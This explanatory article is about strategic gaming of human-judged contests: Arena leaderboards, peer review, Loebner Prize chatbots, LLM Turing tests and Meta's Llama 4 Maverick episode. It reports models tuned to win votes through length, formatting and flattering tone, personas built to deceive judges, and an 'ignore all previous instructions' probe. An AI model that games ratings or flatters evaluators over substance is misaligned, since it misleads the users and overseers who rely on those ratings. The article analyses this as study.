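# Strategic behavior by competitors when human judges decide the result

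## What does it mean to compete for a human judge's verdict?

Many contests have no answer key, so people decide who wins. Judges score figure skaters, scientists recommend which papers a conference should accept, and members of the public vote for the better of two chatbot answers. In 1950 the computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed testing machines with a human judge, who chats by text and tries to tell the program from the person. Others later turned the Turing test into contests with prizes.

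The competitor is whoever gains from a good verdict, such as a chatbot's author, the company behind an AI model or the author of a paper. The protocol is the set of rules for who may enter what, who judges, what the judges see and how their verdicts become a result. Quality is whatever the organizers want to measure. Appeal is everything else that sways judges, such as length, confidence, charm or a famous name. Gaming means raising one's result without raising quality to match. Much of it stays within the rules, and a competitor can do it without planning to, by keeping whatever won last time.

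### How Arena ranks AI models

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a public website where anyone can compare AI models for free. In each comparison, called a "battle", a visitor types any prompt, and two models answer side by side under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor may continue the conversation before voting with one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes as a win for A, a win for B, a tie and a thumbs-down for both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Votes that a visitor casts after seeing the names do not count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The platform picks the pairing, so a fan of one company cannot request its model in order to vote for it.

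In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the platform to researchers, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask for comparisons instead of grades because it is hard to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard. Saying which of two answers is better is easier. They had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) counted 9.2 million votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard alone.

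Ranking models from those votes by average win rate would ignore the strength of their opponents, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates both players' ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight. In December 2023 it switched to the Bradley–Terry model, for reasons given in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site. Chess players improve and decline, whereas most AI models stay fixed after release, so the order of the games should not matter. Arena also has the full record of votes and can fit all the scores at once.

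The Bradley–Terry model gives every competitor a single score. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

A computer searches for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C at 3 to 2, the predicted odds of A beating C are 9 to 4, or a 69% chance. This lets Arena rank two models that have never been compared directly. The method assumes one score per model, so it can't represent a model that is excellent at code but poor at poetry. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that real Arena votes break this one-score rule, which means the scores lose some of the information in the votes.

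For display, Arena multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, which puts them in the range of chess ratings and leaves the predictions alone. The 400 goes with powers of 10 in place of powers of e, as in the Elo code from Arena's own notebook that Zhu (2024), in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, reprints. With a gap of d points between two models, the formula becomes

P(the higher-scored model wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

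and, turned around, d = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) for a win rate of p.

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-ranked model on Arena had a 58% win rate against the twentieth. That win rate corresponds to a rating gap of about 56 points (400 × log₁₀(0.58/0.42)), and voters would still have preferred the twentieth model in 42% of direct contests.

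The top models' scores have since moved closer together. On the November 2026 leaderboard, the first model had 1,527 points and the fifteenth had 1,493, which means the first would win about 55% of battles between them. Another 20 points would move the fifteenth model up to third place. A gain of that size means winning about 53 battles in 100, instead of 50, against a model that was previously its equal. The leaderboard sorts models by raw rank, although Arena also publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, the range of positions that the margins of error allow. In one Arena table, the twentieth model's spread runs from 11th to 32nd.

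### How a conference reviews papers

In peer review, scientists judge one another's work before publication. The main venues in AI research are large conferences, which typically work in five steps.

1. Submission. Authors upload their papers by a deadline, usually with their names removed, and declare conflicts of interest such as shared employers or recent co-authors.
2. Bidding. Reviewers look through titles and abstracts and state which papers they want to review. Each such statement is a bid.
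3. Assignment. Software matches papers to reviewers. It typically combines the bids with a measure of how closely each paper resembles the reviewer's own publications, and it respects conflicts of interest and a cap on each reviewer's load.
4. Scoring. Several reviewers read each paper, write comments and give it a number. Authors can usually reply, and the reviewers may then revise their scores.
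5. Decision. A senior researcher, often called an area chair, weighs the scores, comments and replies and recommends acceptance or rejection. The program chairs have the last word.

An Arena voter is normally a casual visitor with nothing at stake, but a conference reviewer is often a competitor too, with a paper in the same pool. Reviewers also have some say in which papers they get, because they bid on them. There are reasons for both features. The people best able to assess a specialized paper are those who work on the same problem, and bidding helps steer papers toward reviewers who understand them.

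### Three routes to a better verdict

A competitor who wants a better verdict without doing better work can change the entry, choose which entries reach the judges, or influence the judges and their votes.

Changing the entry means making it more appealing to the judge. For example, a developer might train a chatbot to write longer, warmer, tidier answers, or an author might oversell a result in the abstract. When Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model on Arena in 2025, the site's operators complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

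A competitor can improve its odds by choosing which entries reach the judges, without changing the entries themselves. A developer can test many versions and publish only the one that scored best, which is called best-of-N selection. Singh and colleagues tracked 27 unreleased Meta variants on Arena before Llama 4's release. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the rules as of April 2026 still let developers test several variants before release, but the published score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. A developer can also enter identical or nearly identical copies, called clones, and hope that one of them scores well by chance.

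A competitor who influences the judges leaves the entry itself unchanged. Employees of an AI company might learn to recognize their own model by its style and vote for it. An author might ask a friend to bid to review the paper and then review it kindly.

A safeguard against one of these usually does nothing about the others. Hiding the models' names keeps judges from favoring a famous brand, but it doesn't hinder a developer with twenty private variants. Limiting the number of entries doesn't prevent flattering prose.

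Economists call a protocol strategyproof when no participant can gain by misreporting or manipulating, whatever the others do. A majority vote between two candidates is strategyproof, since voting against one's favorite can only hurt. A vote among three is not, because a supporter of a hopeless candidate does better by voting for whichever front-runner they prefer. What counts as manipulation depends on the setting. For example, a reviewer can mark down a rival's good paper, and a developer can enter the same model twice. Hays and colleagues aim for approximate strategyproofness, in which the most a developer could gain from extra entries shrinks as votes accumulate. A strategyproof protocol is not necessarily useful, since even drawing the winner by lot is strategyproof.

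### Dividing effort between quality and appeal

A small model shows when competitors will bother with appeal at all. Let

judged score = quality + w × appeal + noise

where w is the weight that judges put on appeal and noise is luck, which averages out to zero for a single entry. Best-of-N selection exploits the noise, because the best of ten draws tends to be a lucky one. Influencing the judges changes w, or adds votes that have nothing to do with the entry. What remains is how a competitor spends time on the entry itself.

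Suppose a competitor has ten hours, and each hour produces either one unit of quality, worth 1 point, or one unit of appeal, worth w points. If w is 1.5, ten hours of appeal earn 15 points and ten hours of quality earn 10. Any mixture earns something in between, so the competitor spends all ten hours on appeal and the entry gets no better. If the judges become harder to charm and w falls to 0.5, ten hours of appeal earn only 5 points, while ten hours of quality still earn 10. The competitor then spends all ten hours on quality, despite being no more honest than before.

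The switch happens abruptly at w = 1. Cutting the weight from 1.5 to 1.1 doesn't change where the hours go, but cutting it further to 0.9 shifts all of them. Taken literally, this means a half-successful reform of the judging could show no benefit.

Real work usually has diminishing returns. The first hour spent making an answer readable or finding errors helps a lot, and the tenth hardly helps at all. If points grow with the square root of the hours, four hours bring only twice as much as one. The competitor then does best by splitting the time so that the last minute spent on quality adds as many points as the last minute spent on appeal. The share of time that goes to quality is 1/(1 + w²), where w is the weight on appeal. With w at 1.5 that is 31%, or about three hours of the ten. At 1.1 it is 45%, and at 0.5 it is 80%. Effort no longer switches suddenly from appeal to quality. Every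 cut in the weight moves some effort toward quality, but some keeps going into appeal for as long as judges reward it at all. A competitor who has already made the easy improvements in quality needs more time for the next one, which makes working on appeal more attractive by comparison. If so, the temptation should be strongest near the top of a mature leaderboard.

The idea behind this arithmetic comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study an employer who pays a worker for measured results when some parts of the job are hard to measure. The worker divides effort among the parts to maximize expected pay minus the personal cost of effort, which rises at an increasing rate, with an allowance for risk. Raising the reward for one part makes the worker try harder but draws attention away from the other parts. Their leading example is the dispute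 over paying teachers by their students' test scores, where critics feared that drilling for the test would crowd out curiosity and writing. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave classes the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve a performance rating. Their framework covers this case too, because it allows unwanted activities to affect the measured results.

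Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a flat wage that ignores measured performance, even when part of the job can be measured well. The case for rewarding the measurable part weakens as the other parts become harder to measure. A leaderboard has no equivalent of a flat wage, because its purpose is to rank, but the same reasoning applies to how much should depend on the ranking. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can get more of one activity by making the competing activity less profitable, which in a judged contest means lowering w.

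Goodhart's law expresses the same worry. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them as levers of control, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its usual wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the effort model, the law holds only in some cases. Scores follow quality fairly well while nobody is competing for them, since differences in appeal are then mostly accidental. Once a high score brings customers or a career, competitors put effort into appeal and the score becomes a poorer guide to quality. But when an hour of appeal earns only half a point, competition for the score pushes all the effort into quality, as the organizers hoped. How much harm a target does depends on how many points appeal earns, which has to be measured case by case.

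### When is pleasing the judge an improvement?

So far we have treated quality and appeal as separate, but people often disagree about which of the two a feature adds to. Suppose two answers contain the same facts, but one is a solid block of text and the other uses short sentences under clear headings. If the second wins more votes, its readers have probably found what they needed sooner and misread less of it, and most people would call it the better answer. If it also opened with a compliment to the user and ended with a cheerful summary, it might win still more votes, but it would be much harder to say what the reader had gained.

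On some questions, the judges' preference is what the organizers want to measure. The best wedding toast is more or less the one people like best. LMArena describes human preferences as "subjective, diverse, and complex" and as essential to building better AI, and by that standard a company that trains its model to win votes is doing what the leaderboard rewards. This reasoning is weaker when an answer can be wrong. Someone who asks about a drug dose may prefer the confident answer to the correct one, and Arena records the vote before the user has acted on either. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which is good evidence about ordinary answers but weaker evidence about answers that a developer has tuned to win votes.

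One practical check is whether a gain carries over to other tests. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Whether such training counts as improvement or gaming can depend on how people read the score. The model did get better at the kinds of requests Arena's visitors make, but many people read the leaderboard as a guide to general ability, and the higher score would mislead them.

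Organizers have to decide which influences on a verdict should count, and Arena made two such decisions in a single update. Since March 2026 the site has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these battles favored the answer on the left and also favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. The left-hand advantage is purely a matter of appeal, because position on the screen is not part of an answer. The company advantage is harder to classify, because some voters may have valued an answer that matched the tone and habits of what came before, which is useful in the middle of a task. Arena treated both as bias and added a term for each to its Bradley–Terry fit, so that neither counts toward a model's score.

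## How did entrants win Turing-test contests?

Hugh Loebner, a New York theater-equipment manufacturer, founded the best-known Turing-test contest, the Loebner Prize. It was first held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Loebner promised $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test and, until one did, a smaller annual prize for the program the judges found most human. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who was a referee at the first contest, described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

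The organizers knew that no program of the time could pass as human under free questioning, so they added two rules. Each contestant chose one topic, and the judges had to stick to it. The judges also had to talk as they would with any other person, without "trickery or guile". One suggested test was whether you might say the same thing to a stranger on an airplane. Judges could ask whether there are any zoos in Washington, but not whether Washington is bigger than a breadbasket.

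The organizers used a newspaper advertisement to recruit ten judges with no special expertise in computer science. The judges chatted with six programs and with people hidden in a back room. Each judge then ranked them all from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. The organizers had planned to use four hidden people and allow about fifteen minutes per conversation, but equipment failures left only two people, and the organizers cut conversations to about seven minutes to meet press deadlines.

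Both people ranked above all six programs on average. Even so, five of the ten judges took the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, for a human. Three judges took a woman who talked about Shakespeare for a computer, at least one because she knew too much. Shieber thought the format might account for one or two of the errors. The judges knew that at least two contestants were human, and only two people were left in the contest, so a judge who labeled one of them a machine had to label a machine human.

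The rules changed over the years. The 1995 contest dropped the topic limit, and its judges all worked in the computer industry, most of them as journalists. Hutchens (1996) reports in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* that the programs did considerably worse. Loebner also required grand-prize winners to handle sound and pictures. In an email, Loebner (2001) recalled adding this requirement after the prize committee had resigned en masse, and said it provoked a storm of protest online. Interviews lengthened from ten minutes in 2009 to 25 in 2010.

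The smaller prize still went to the best program entered, however poor it was. To win it, a program only had to seem less mechanical than the others, which is much easier than seeming human.

### The entrants' techniques

Weintraub won in 1991 largely through the choice of topic, "whimsical conversation", which is a style rather than a subject. Judges could take the program's nonsensical replies as whimsy. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how a judge could have identified the program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times. The rules prohibited both as trickery. Shieber thought Weintraub had found a loophole and deserved to win.

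Shieber called this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after an earlier program by Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, because real patients also ignored questions and changed the subject. An entrant using the strategy chooses a character whose normal behavior looks like a program's failures. In 1991 another entrant's program talked like a seven-year-old, and one judge believed it.

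Thomas Whalen, who won in 1994, wrote a more elaborate character, a cleaner who barely read and worked nights. The cleaner therefore missed the newspapers and prime-time television, which gave the program an excuse for not knowing the news. He was also in trouble at work over a stolen radio, a story meant to make judges ask questions for which Whalen had prepared answers. This approach suited a contest with a fixed topic. When the contest dropped its topic limit in 1995, judges preferred to raise their own subjects, and Whalen lost to Weintraub. According to Hutchens, Whalen explained the loss by saying that judges had little patience with "I don't know" but tolerated irrelevant replies.

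A program could also use up the interview on a subject its programmers had prepared. *Human-Computer Conversation* recounts that the 1997 winner, CONVERSE, was written to express strong opinions about President Clinton and about a couple he had welcomed to the White House the night before. It narrowly beat an Australian program written as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. Because the interview was short, talking about Clinton left the judge less time to raise subjects the programmers had not foreseen.

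Programs were replying with questions before the contest existed. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, played a psychotherapist who turned the patient's statements into questions. Weintraub's program did much the same and tended to end a reply by asking how something made the judge feel. A judge told to converse naturally would be inclined to answer, which gave the program more words to work with. Hutchens read the 1995 transcripts and thought the closing questions rarely worked on judges who were free to ignore them.

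Some tricks involved the way a program typed rather than the content of its messages. In the mid-1990s judges could watch each message appear letter by letter, so a perfect paragraph that appeared all at once was clearly the work of a program. Hutchens therefore had to simulate typing speed, pauses for thought and typing errors. Another entrant made a program type so slowly that a judge had time for only one or two questions. This worked because the interview had a time limit but no minimum number of questions. Later rules controlled typing speed.

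Hutchens's own entry, HeX, shows how little it took to win. Hutchens gave the project one month, February 1996, in order to show that the contest was futile. The preparation consisted mostly of reading the transcripts of earlier contests. They suggested that the biggest giveaway was a program repeating itself word for word, and that long replies seemed more human than short ones. HeX went through a list of methods until one produced a reply:

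1. Look for keywords in the judge's sentence and use a matching prewritten reply that had not come up before.
2. Check for common trick questions, such as arithmetic or nonsense words, and answer with a joke.
3. Generate a random sentence, and use it if it contained at least two of the judge's keywords.
4. Fit the judge's own words into one of hundreds of templates. Asked what a "glooble" was, for example, the program would say it didn't know what a glooble was.

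If its other tactics failed, HeX accused the judge of bad grammar. It won the 1996 prize, beating programs that had taken years to write. Publishing the transcripts was good scientific practice, but it also let entrants prepare for the judges' favorite traps.

By 2010, entrants could handle one of the questions that Weintraub had said would expose the 1991 winner. Wilcox and Wilcox (2011) explain in *Suzette, the Most Human Computer* that their program, Suzette, stored its remarks by topic and worked through them in order whenever it controlled the conversation. It could also detect a repeated question. When one judge kept asking who it was voting for, Suzette first gave an evasive reply, then scripted replies that sounded increasingly angry, then bored. The judge decided that such a fitting emotional reaction must come from a human. Suzette won the 2010 contest, having fooled one of the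 four judges.

### Eugene Goostman

The most famous claim that a program had passed the Turing test before language models came from a different contest. On 7 June 2014, at an event marking sixty years since Turing's death, 33% of the judges thought that a program called Eugene Goostman was human, and the organizer, Kevin Warwick, announced that it had passed. Its three programmers had given it the persona of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges would forgive mistakes in English and gaps in general knowledge. PARRY had used the same strategy, but its persona did not excuse bad grammar.

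The claim of a pass relied on a figure of 30%. Turing had predicted that by about the year 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. But as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, this was a forecast, separate from the test itself, which was whether a questioner would be wrong as often with a machine as when a man was pretending to be a woman. Goostman had scored 29% at a similar event in 2012, only a few percentage points below the result that was announced as historic. Weintraub's program had fooled half its judges in 1991, though under much more lenient rules. When Weintraub advertised it as the first program to pass the Turing test, the Loebner committee threatened to sue.

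### Was the prize worth having?

Shieber argued that the Loebner Prize had no clear purpose and could not produce a useful result. He compared it with the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, offered in 1959 and won in 1977. By 1959 engineers understood the basic science, and the prize gave them a reason to combine what they knew. If someone had offered an annual prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time, the first winner would have put springs on a pair of shoes. With only a year until the next contest, everyone else would have built bigger springs, and nobody would have had time to invent the wing. Shieber wanted the money to go to promising research, which experts would choose much as they choose Nobel laureates.

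In Shieber's view, limiting the topic made the tricks more effective without making the task any simpler. Talking sensibly about Washington can still require knowledge of architecture, food or marmosets.

Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that the main purpose was to develop the Turing test itself. Philosophers and AI researchers had argued about the test for decades without anyone running it, and he thought nobody had even asked some important questions about it. In his view, Shieber's article about "lessons" supported the point. In a later letter to the magazine Salon, Loebner (2003) asked how the contest still differed from what Turing had described, now that the "horrible" topic restriction was gone.

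Shieber was right that the prize would encourage tricks rather than progress in AI. HeX comes close to demonstrating this directly, and the language models that eventually did much better came from research unconnected to the prize. Loebner has a point too, since the contests taught people a good deal about judges, who accept nonsense from the right character and treat rudeness or a spelling mistake as a sign of humanity. But these findings are about what sways a verdict, and we can learn very little from them about progress in AI.

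### The same model with and without a persona

A controlled experiment can measure how much the character matters. Jones and Bergen ran one in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), and the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a longer test. The judge chats with a person and a program on a split screen, and after five minutes has to say which is the person. Judges who can't tell the difference will pick the program half the time.

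The researchers recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They analyzed 1,023 games. Some models received only a basic prompt, which told them to convince the judge that they were human and gave them the game's instructions and some recent news. Others received similar information plus the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang. The software delayed each message according to its length, much as Hutchens had done in 1996.

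Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73% of games when it used the persona and 36% when it didn't. For Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the figures were 56% and 38%. Judges picked GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, in 21% of games without a persona, about as often as they picked a version of ELIZA (23%).

The researchers assigned programs to judges at random, so the extra instructions very probably caused the difference. On the rating scale that Arena uses, going from 36% to 73% against the same opponents would raise a program's rating by about 270 points. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona by trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and keeping the best. However, they measured the win rates in new games, so the 73% is not just the luckiest of many results.

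The experiment is evidence against the Turing test as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with either prompt, and GPT-4o was far more capable than ELIZA but did no better with these judges. Only 12% of games included the kind of knowledge and reasoning questions that Turing had in mind. Judges mostly made small talk, and the most common reason they gave for a verdict was the way the witness wrote. Several judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

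Jones and Bergen don't think that the need for a persona invalidates the pass, because every program needs instructions and a language model without any would reveal that it was an AI. They also argue that tricks can't fully explain the result, since the model has to seem more human than a real person in at least half the games. With the same persona, GPT-4.5 did 17 percentage points better than LLaMa, which partly supports them because it shows that the underlying model mattered too. But the real people had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that these people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had also told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

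Whether the persona makes an entry better or only more appealing to judges depends on what the test is for. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and for that purpose a convincing teenager is a better entry. If the test is meant to measure intelligence, the persona only adds appeal, and it roughly doubled GPT-4.5's result.

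### Did longer interviews and better questions help?

Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with fifteen minutes per game and 205 new people from Prolific. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. In the five-minute games with Prolific participants, the figures were 65% for LLaMa and 27% for ELIZA. The extra time may have helped the judges a little, though LLaMa's drop could easily be chance. Judges were still right less than half the time against either language model.

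Making the judge compare a program directly with a person may matter more than giving the judge a few extra minutes. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports an earlier experiment in which each judge talked to only one partner and decided whether it was human. GPT-4o with a persona passed as human 77% of the time, and real people passed 71% of the time. A judge in that format can call everyone human, which raises the pass rates of both programs and people.

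The longest recent interviews took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do badly in Finnish, because there is less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. The model wrote its own role prompt from a description of the game, and the researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is small, so the study may have missed a modest advantage for the judges. The games were also less thorough than their length suggests, since participants were answering someone else's questions while asking their own, and each judge asked only about five on average.

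When the Finnish judges based a verdict on style, such as wording, grammar or slang, they were wrong more often than right, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human and the model could write it. Questions that probed the known weaknesses of language models seemed to work better, although the evidence for this was weaker. Jones and Bergen similarly found that judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

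Wilcox and Wilcox advised Loebner judges never to let the program choose the subject and to avoid simple questions of fact or opinion. They suggested asking how a horse resembles a Sherman tank, or telling the program to put an x at the end of every word. The 1991 rules had prohibited such tactics. Wilcox and Wilcox warned that these questions would eventually stop working, and a current language model can handle both. Judges in the Jones and Bergen experiments who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently more accurate. Shared background may be more useful. The San Diego students, who could ask each other about campus life, picked LLaMa with its persona as the human in 45% of games, compared with 65% for the Prolific participants.

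The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have bet $20,000 on a much stricter test. Kurzweil says that a machine will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and Kapor says that none will. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil was unimpressed by Goostman, posted a transcript to show why, and expected a long run of dubious claims before a real pass.

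KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the terms of a bet. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must be called human by at least two of the three judges, and its median rank for humanness must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. These conditions are hard to meet, since a computer would fail the first one half the time even if the judges tossed coins.

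The bet's rules let the computer and the people invent their life histories, so a program could still pose as a 13-year-old from Ukraine, but its programmers would have to make the persona convincing for six hours of questioning. A committee that includes Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they appoint, picks the judges, who don't have to be experts. Kurzweil or another committee member can call for sessions before the final one in 2029 if they raise the money. Since one pass is enough to win the bet, a borderline program could get several tries.

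## How much can style raise a rating without better substance?

Arena's voters, like the judges in Turing tests, respond partly to how an answer is written. Meta provided the best-known example in April 2025 with its Llama 4 Maverick model.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Maverick as an open model, which anyone could download and run. It announced an Arena score of 1,417 for the model, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, testers then discovered that the version on Arena was not the one they could download. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental".

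Meta told the news site The Verge that it had experimented with all kinds of versions and had tuned this one for chat. Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, and the version's name included the word "experimental". But readers of the leaderboard were not told that the score belonged to a model they couldn't get.

LMArena, as the site was then called, published more than 2,000 of the battles. In these, Meta's model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". It promised to update the rules and add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd.

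Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users noticed to services that were still setting up the new models. That may explain some poor results elsewhere, but not why Meta's announcement quoted a different version's score. According to Willison, Mark Zuckerberg later said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the released version had no such tuning and so ranked lower.

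We can't attribute the fall from second to 32nd place to style alone. The Decoder noted that score differences between models were often marginal, so a modest loss of points could drop a model many places. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested many private variants, so the one it picked may have scored well partly by luck. The two versions may also have differed in substance.

Arena's rules of April 2026 are stricter. A developer who launches a model on Arena shortly before its general release must confirm in writing that the Arena version and the released version are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. For public models, developers can still choose the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. They can use it to ask for friendlier or longer answers.

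### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, a five-step method meant to separate how an answer looks from how good it is.

1. For each battle, count the tokens (words or pieces of words) in both answers. Also count the headings, lists and bold passages.
2. For each feature, divide the difference between the two answers by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens get a value of 0.02, because readers will hardly notice the difference. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens get 0.33, although the gap is also 20 tokens.
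3. Rescale the features so that their effects can be compared.
4. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes with one extra term for each feature.
5. Rank the models by their own scores and ignore the extra terms.

With length as the only feature, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × z))

where a and b are the models' scores, z is the length value from step 2, positive when A's answer is longer, and g is the weight that voters put on length. The computer estimates g together with the scores, and the same g applies to every model.

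Suppose a wordy model and a terse model meet in 1,000 battles. In 800 of them, the wordy model gives an answer twice as long and wins 54% of the time. In the other 200, the two answers are equally long, and the wordy model wins 48% of the time. Overall it wins 52.8% of the battles, which puts it about 19 points ahead on Arena's scale.

Adding the length term reverses the ranking. When the answers are equally long, z is zero, so the wordy model's 48% win rate depends only on the models' scores and puts it 14 points behind. When its answer is twice as long, z is 1/3 and its win rate rises to 54%. The regression attributes the rise to length, which gives g a value of about 0.72 and makes a doubling of length worth 42 points. The calculation depends on the 200 battles with equal lengths. If one model's answers were always twice as long, the regression could not separate the effects of length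 and quality using these votes alone, and the estimate of g would have to come from battles between other models.

Controlling for style moved some models a long way on the August 2024 leaderboard. Models shared a rank when the votes did not show which was better.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
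| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

When the ratings were adjusted for style, two small, cheap models lost the most and Anthropic's Claude models gained. Users had been asking LMSYS why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and style seems to be a good part of the reason. The top-ranked model stayed first under every version of the adjustment.

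### Which features win votes?

Length matters most by far. With all four features in the regression, LMSYS estimated coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If step 3 uses the usual rescaling, each coefficient is the effect of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between battles. In that case, a typical length advantage raises a model's win rate against an equal model from 50% to 56%, equivalent to about 43 rating points, and each of the three kinds of formatting adds 3 to 5 points.

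These coefficients depend on what else is in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then also reflects the effect of length.

The preference for length was much the same in 2025. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) put the coefficient for length at 0.238. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found the same preference on a separate leaderboard run by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These raw win rates include any real advantage of the models that write longer answers. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

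Scale AI's users also preferred well-formatted answers. OpenAI's o3 often sent plain text without headings or lists, and controlling for formatting raised it from ninth place to fifth. Users even favored answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but says there may be another explanation.

In the LMArena study, emoji had a coefficient of −0.004, which is practically zero. So the emoji in Maverick's answers probably did little for its score, and the length of the answers is more likely to have raised it.

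LMArena had a Gemini model sort answers by tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A 64% win rate corresponds to about 100 rating points, but very positive answers may also be longer or come from better models. In the regression, which controls for both, the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.029, about an eighth of the coefficient for length.

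Neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones slightly more often than not, probably because, as Arena suggests, some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

These regressions don't include separate variables for confidence or flattery. Flattery overlaps with a very positive tone. LMArena's example of an answer with that tone begins by calling the question "very specific and delightful". But the tone classes also include plain friendliness, so the coefficient doesn't measure how much compliments alone affect a rating.

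Confidence helps a competitor if judges don't penalize confident mistakes, and some evidence suggests they don't. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Factual errors are harder to notice than brevity because a reader has to know or look up the facts.

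### What style control misses and what it removes

Style control corrects only for the features it includes. According to The Decoder, turning it on moved the experimental version of Maverick from second place to fifth, while the released version ranked 32nd. If the two versions had differed only in length and formatting, the experimental one should have fallen much further. Some of its remaining advantage may have come from tone, since it and xAI's Grok-3 lost places when LMArena controlled for tone and emoji as well as style. Claude 3.7, whose writing is more subdued, moved up.

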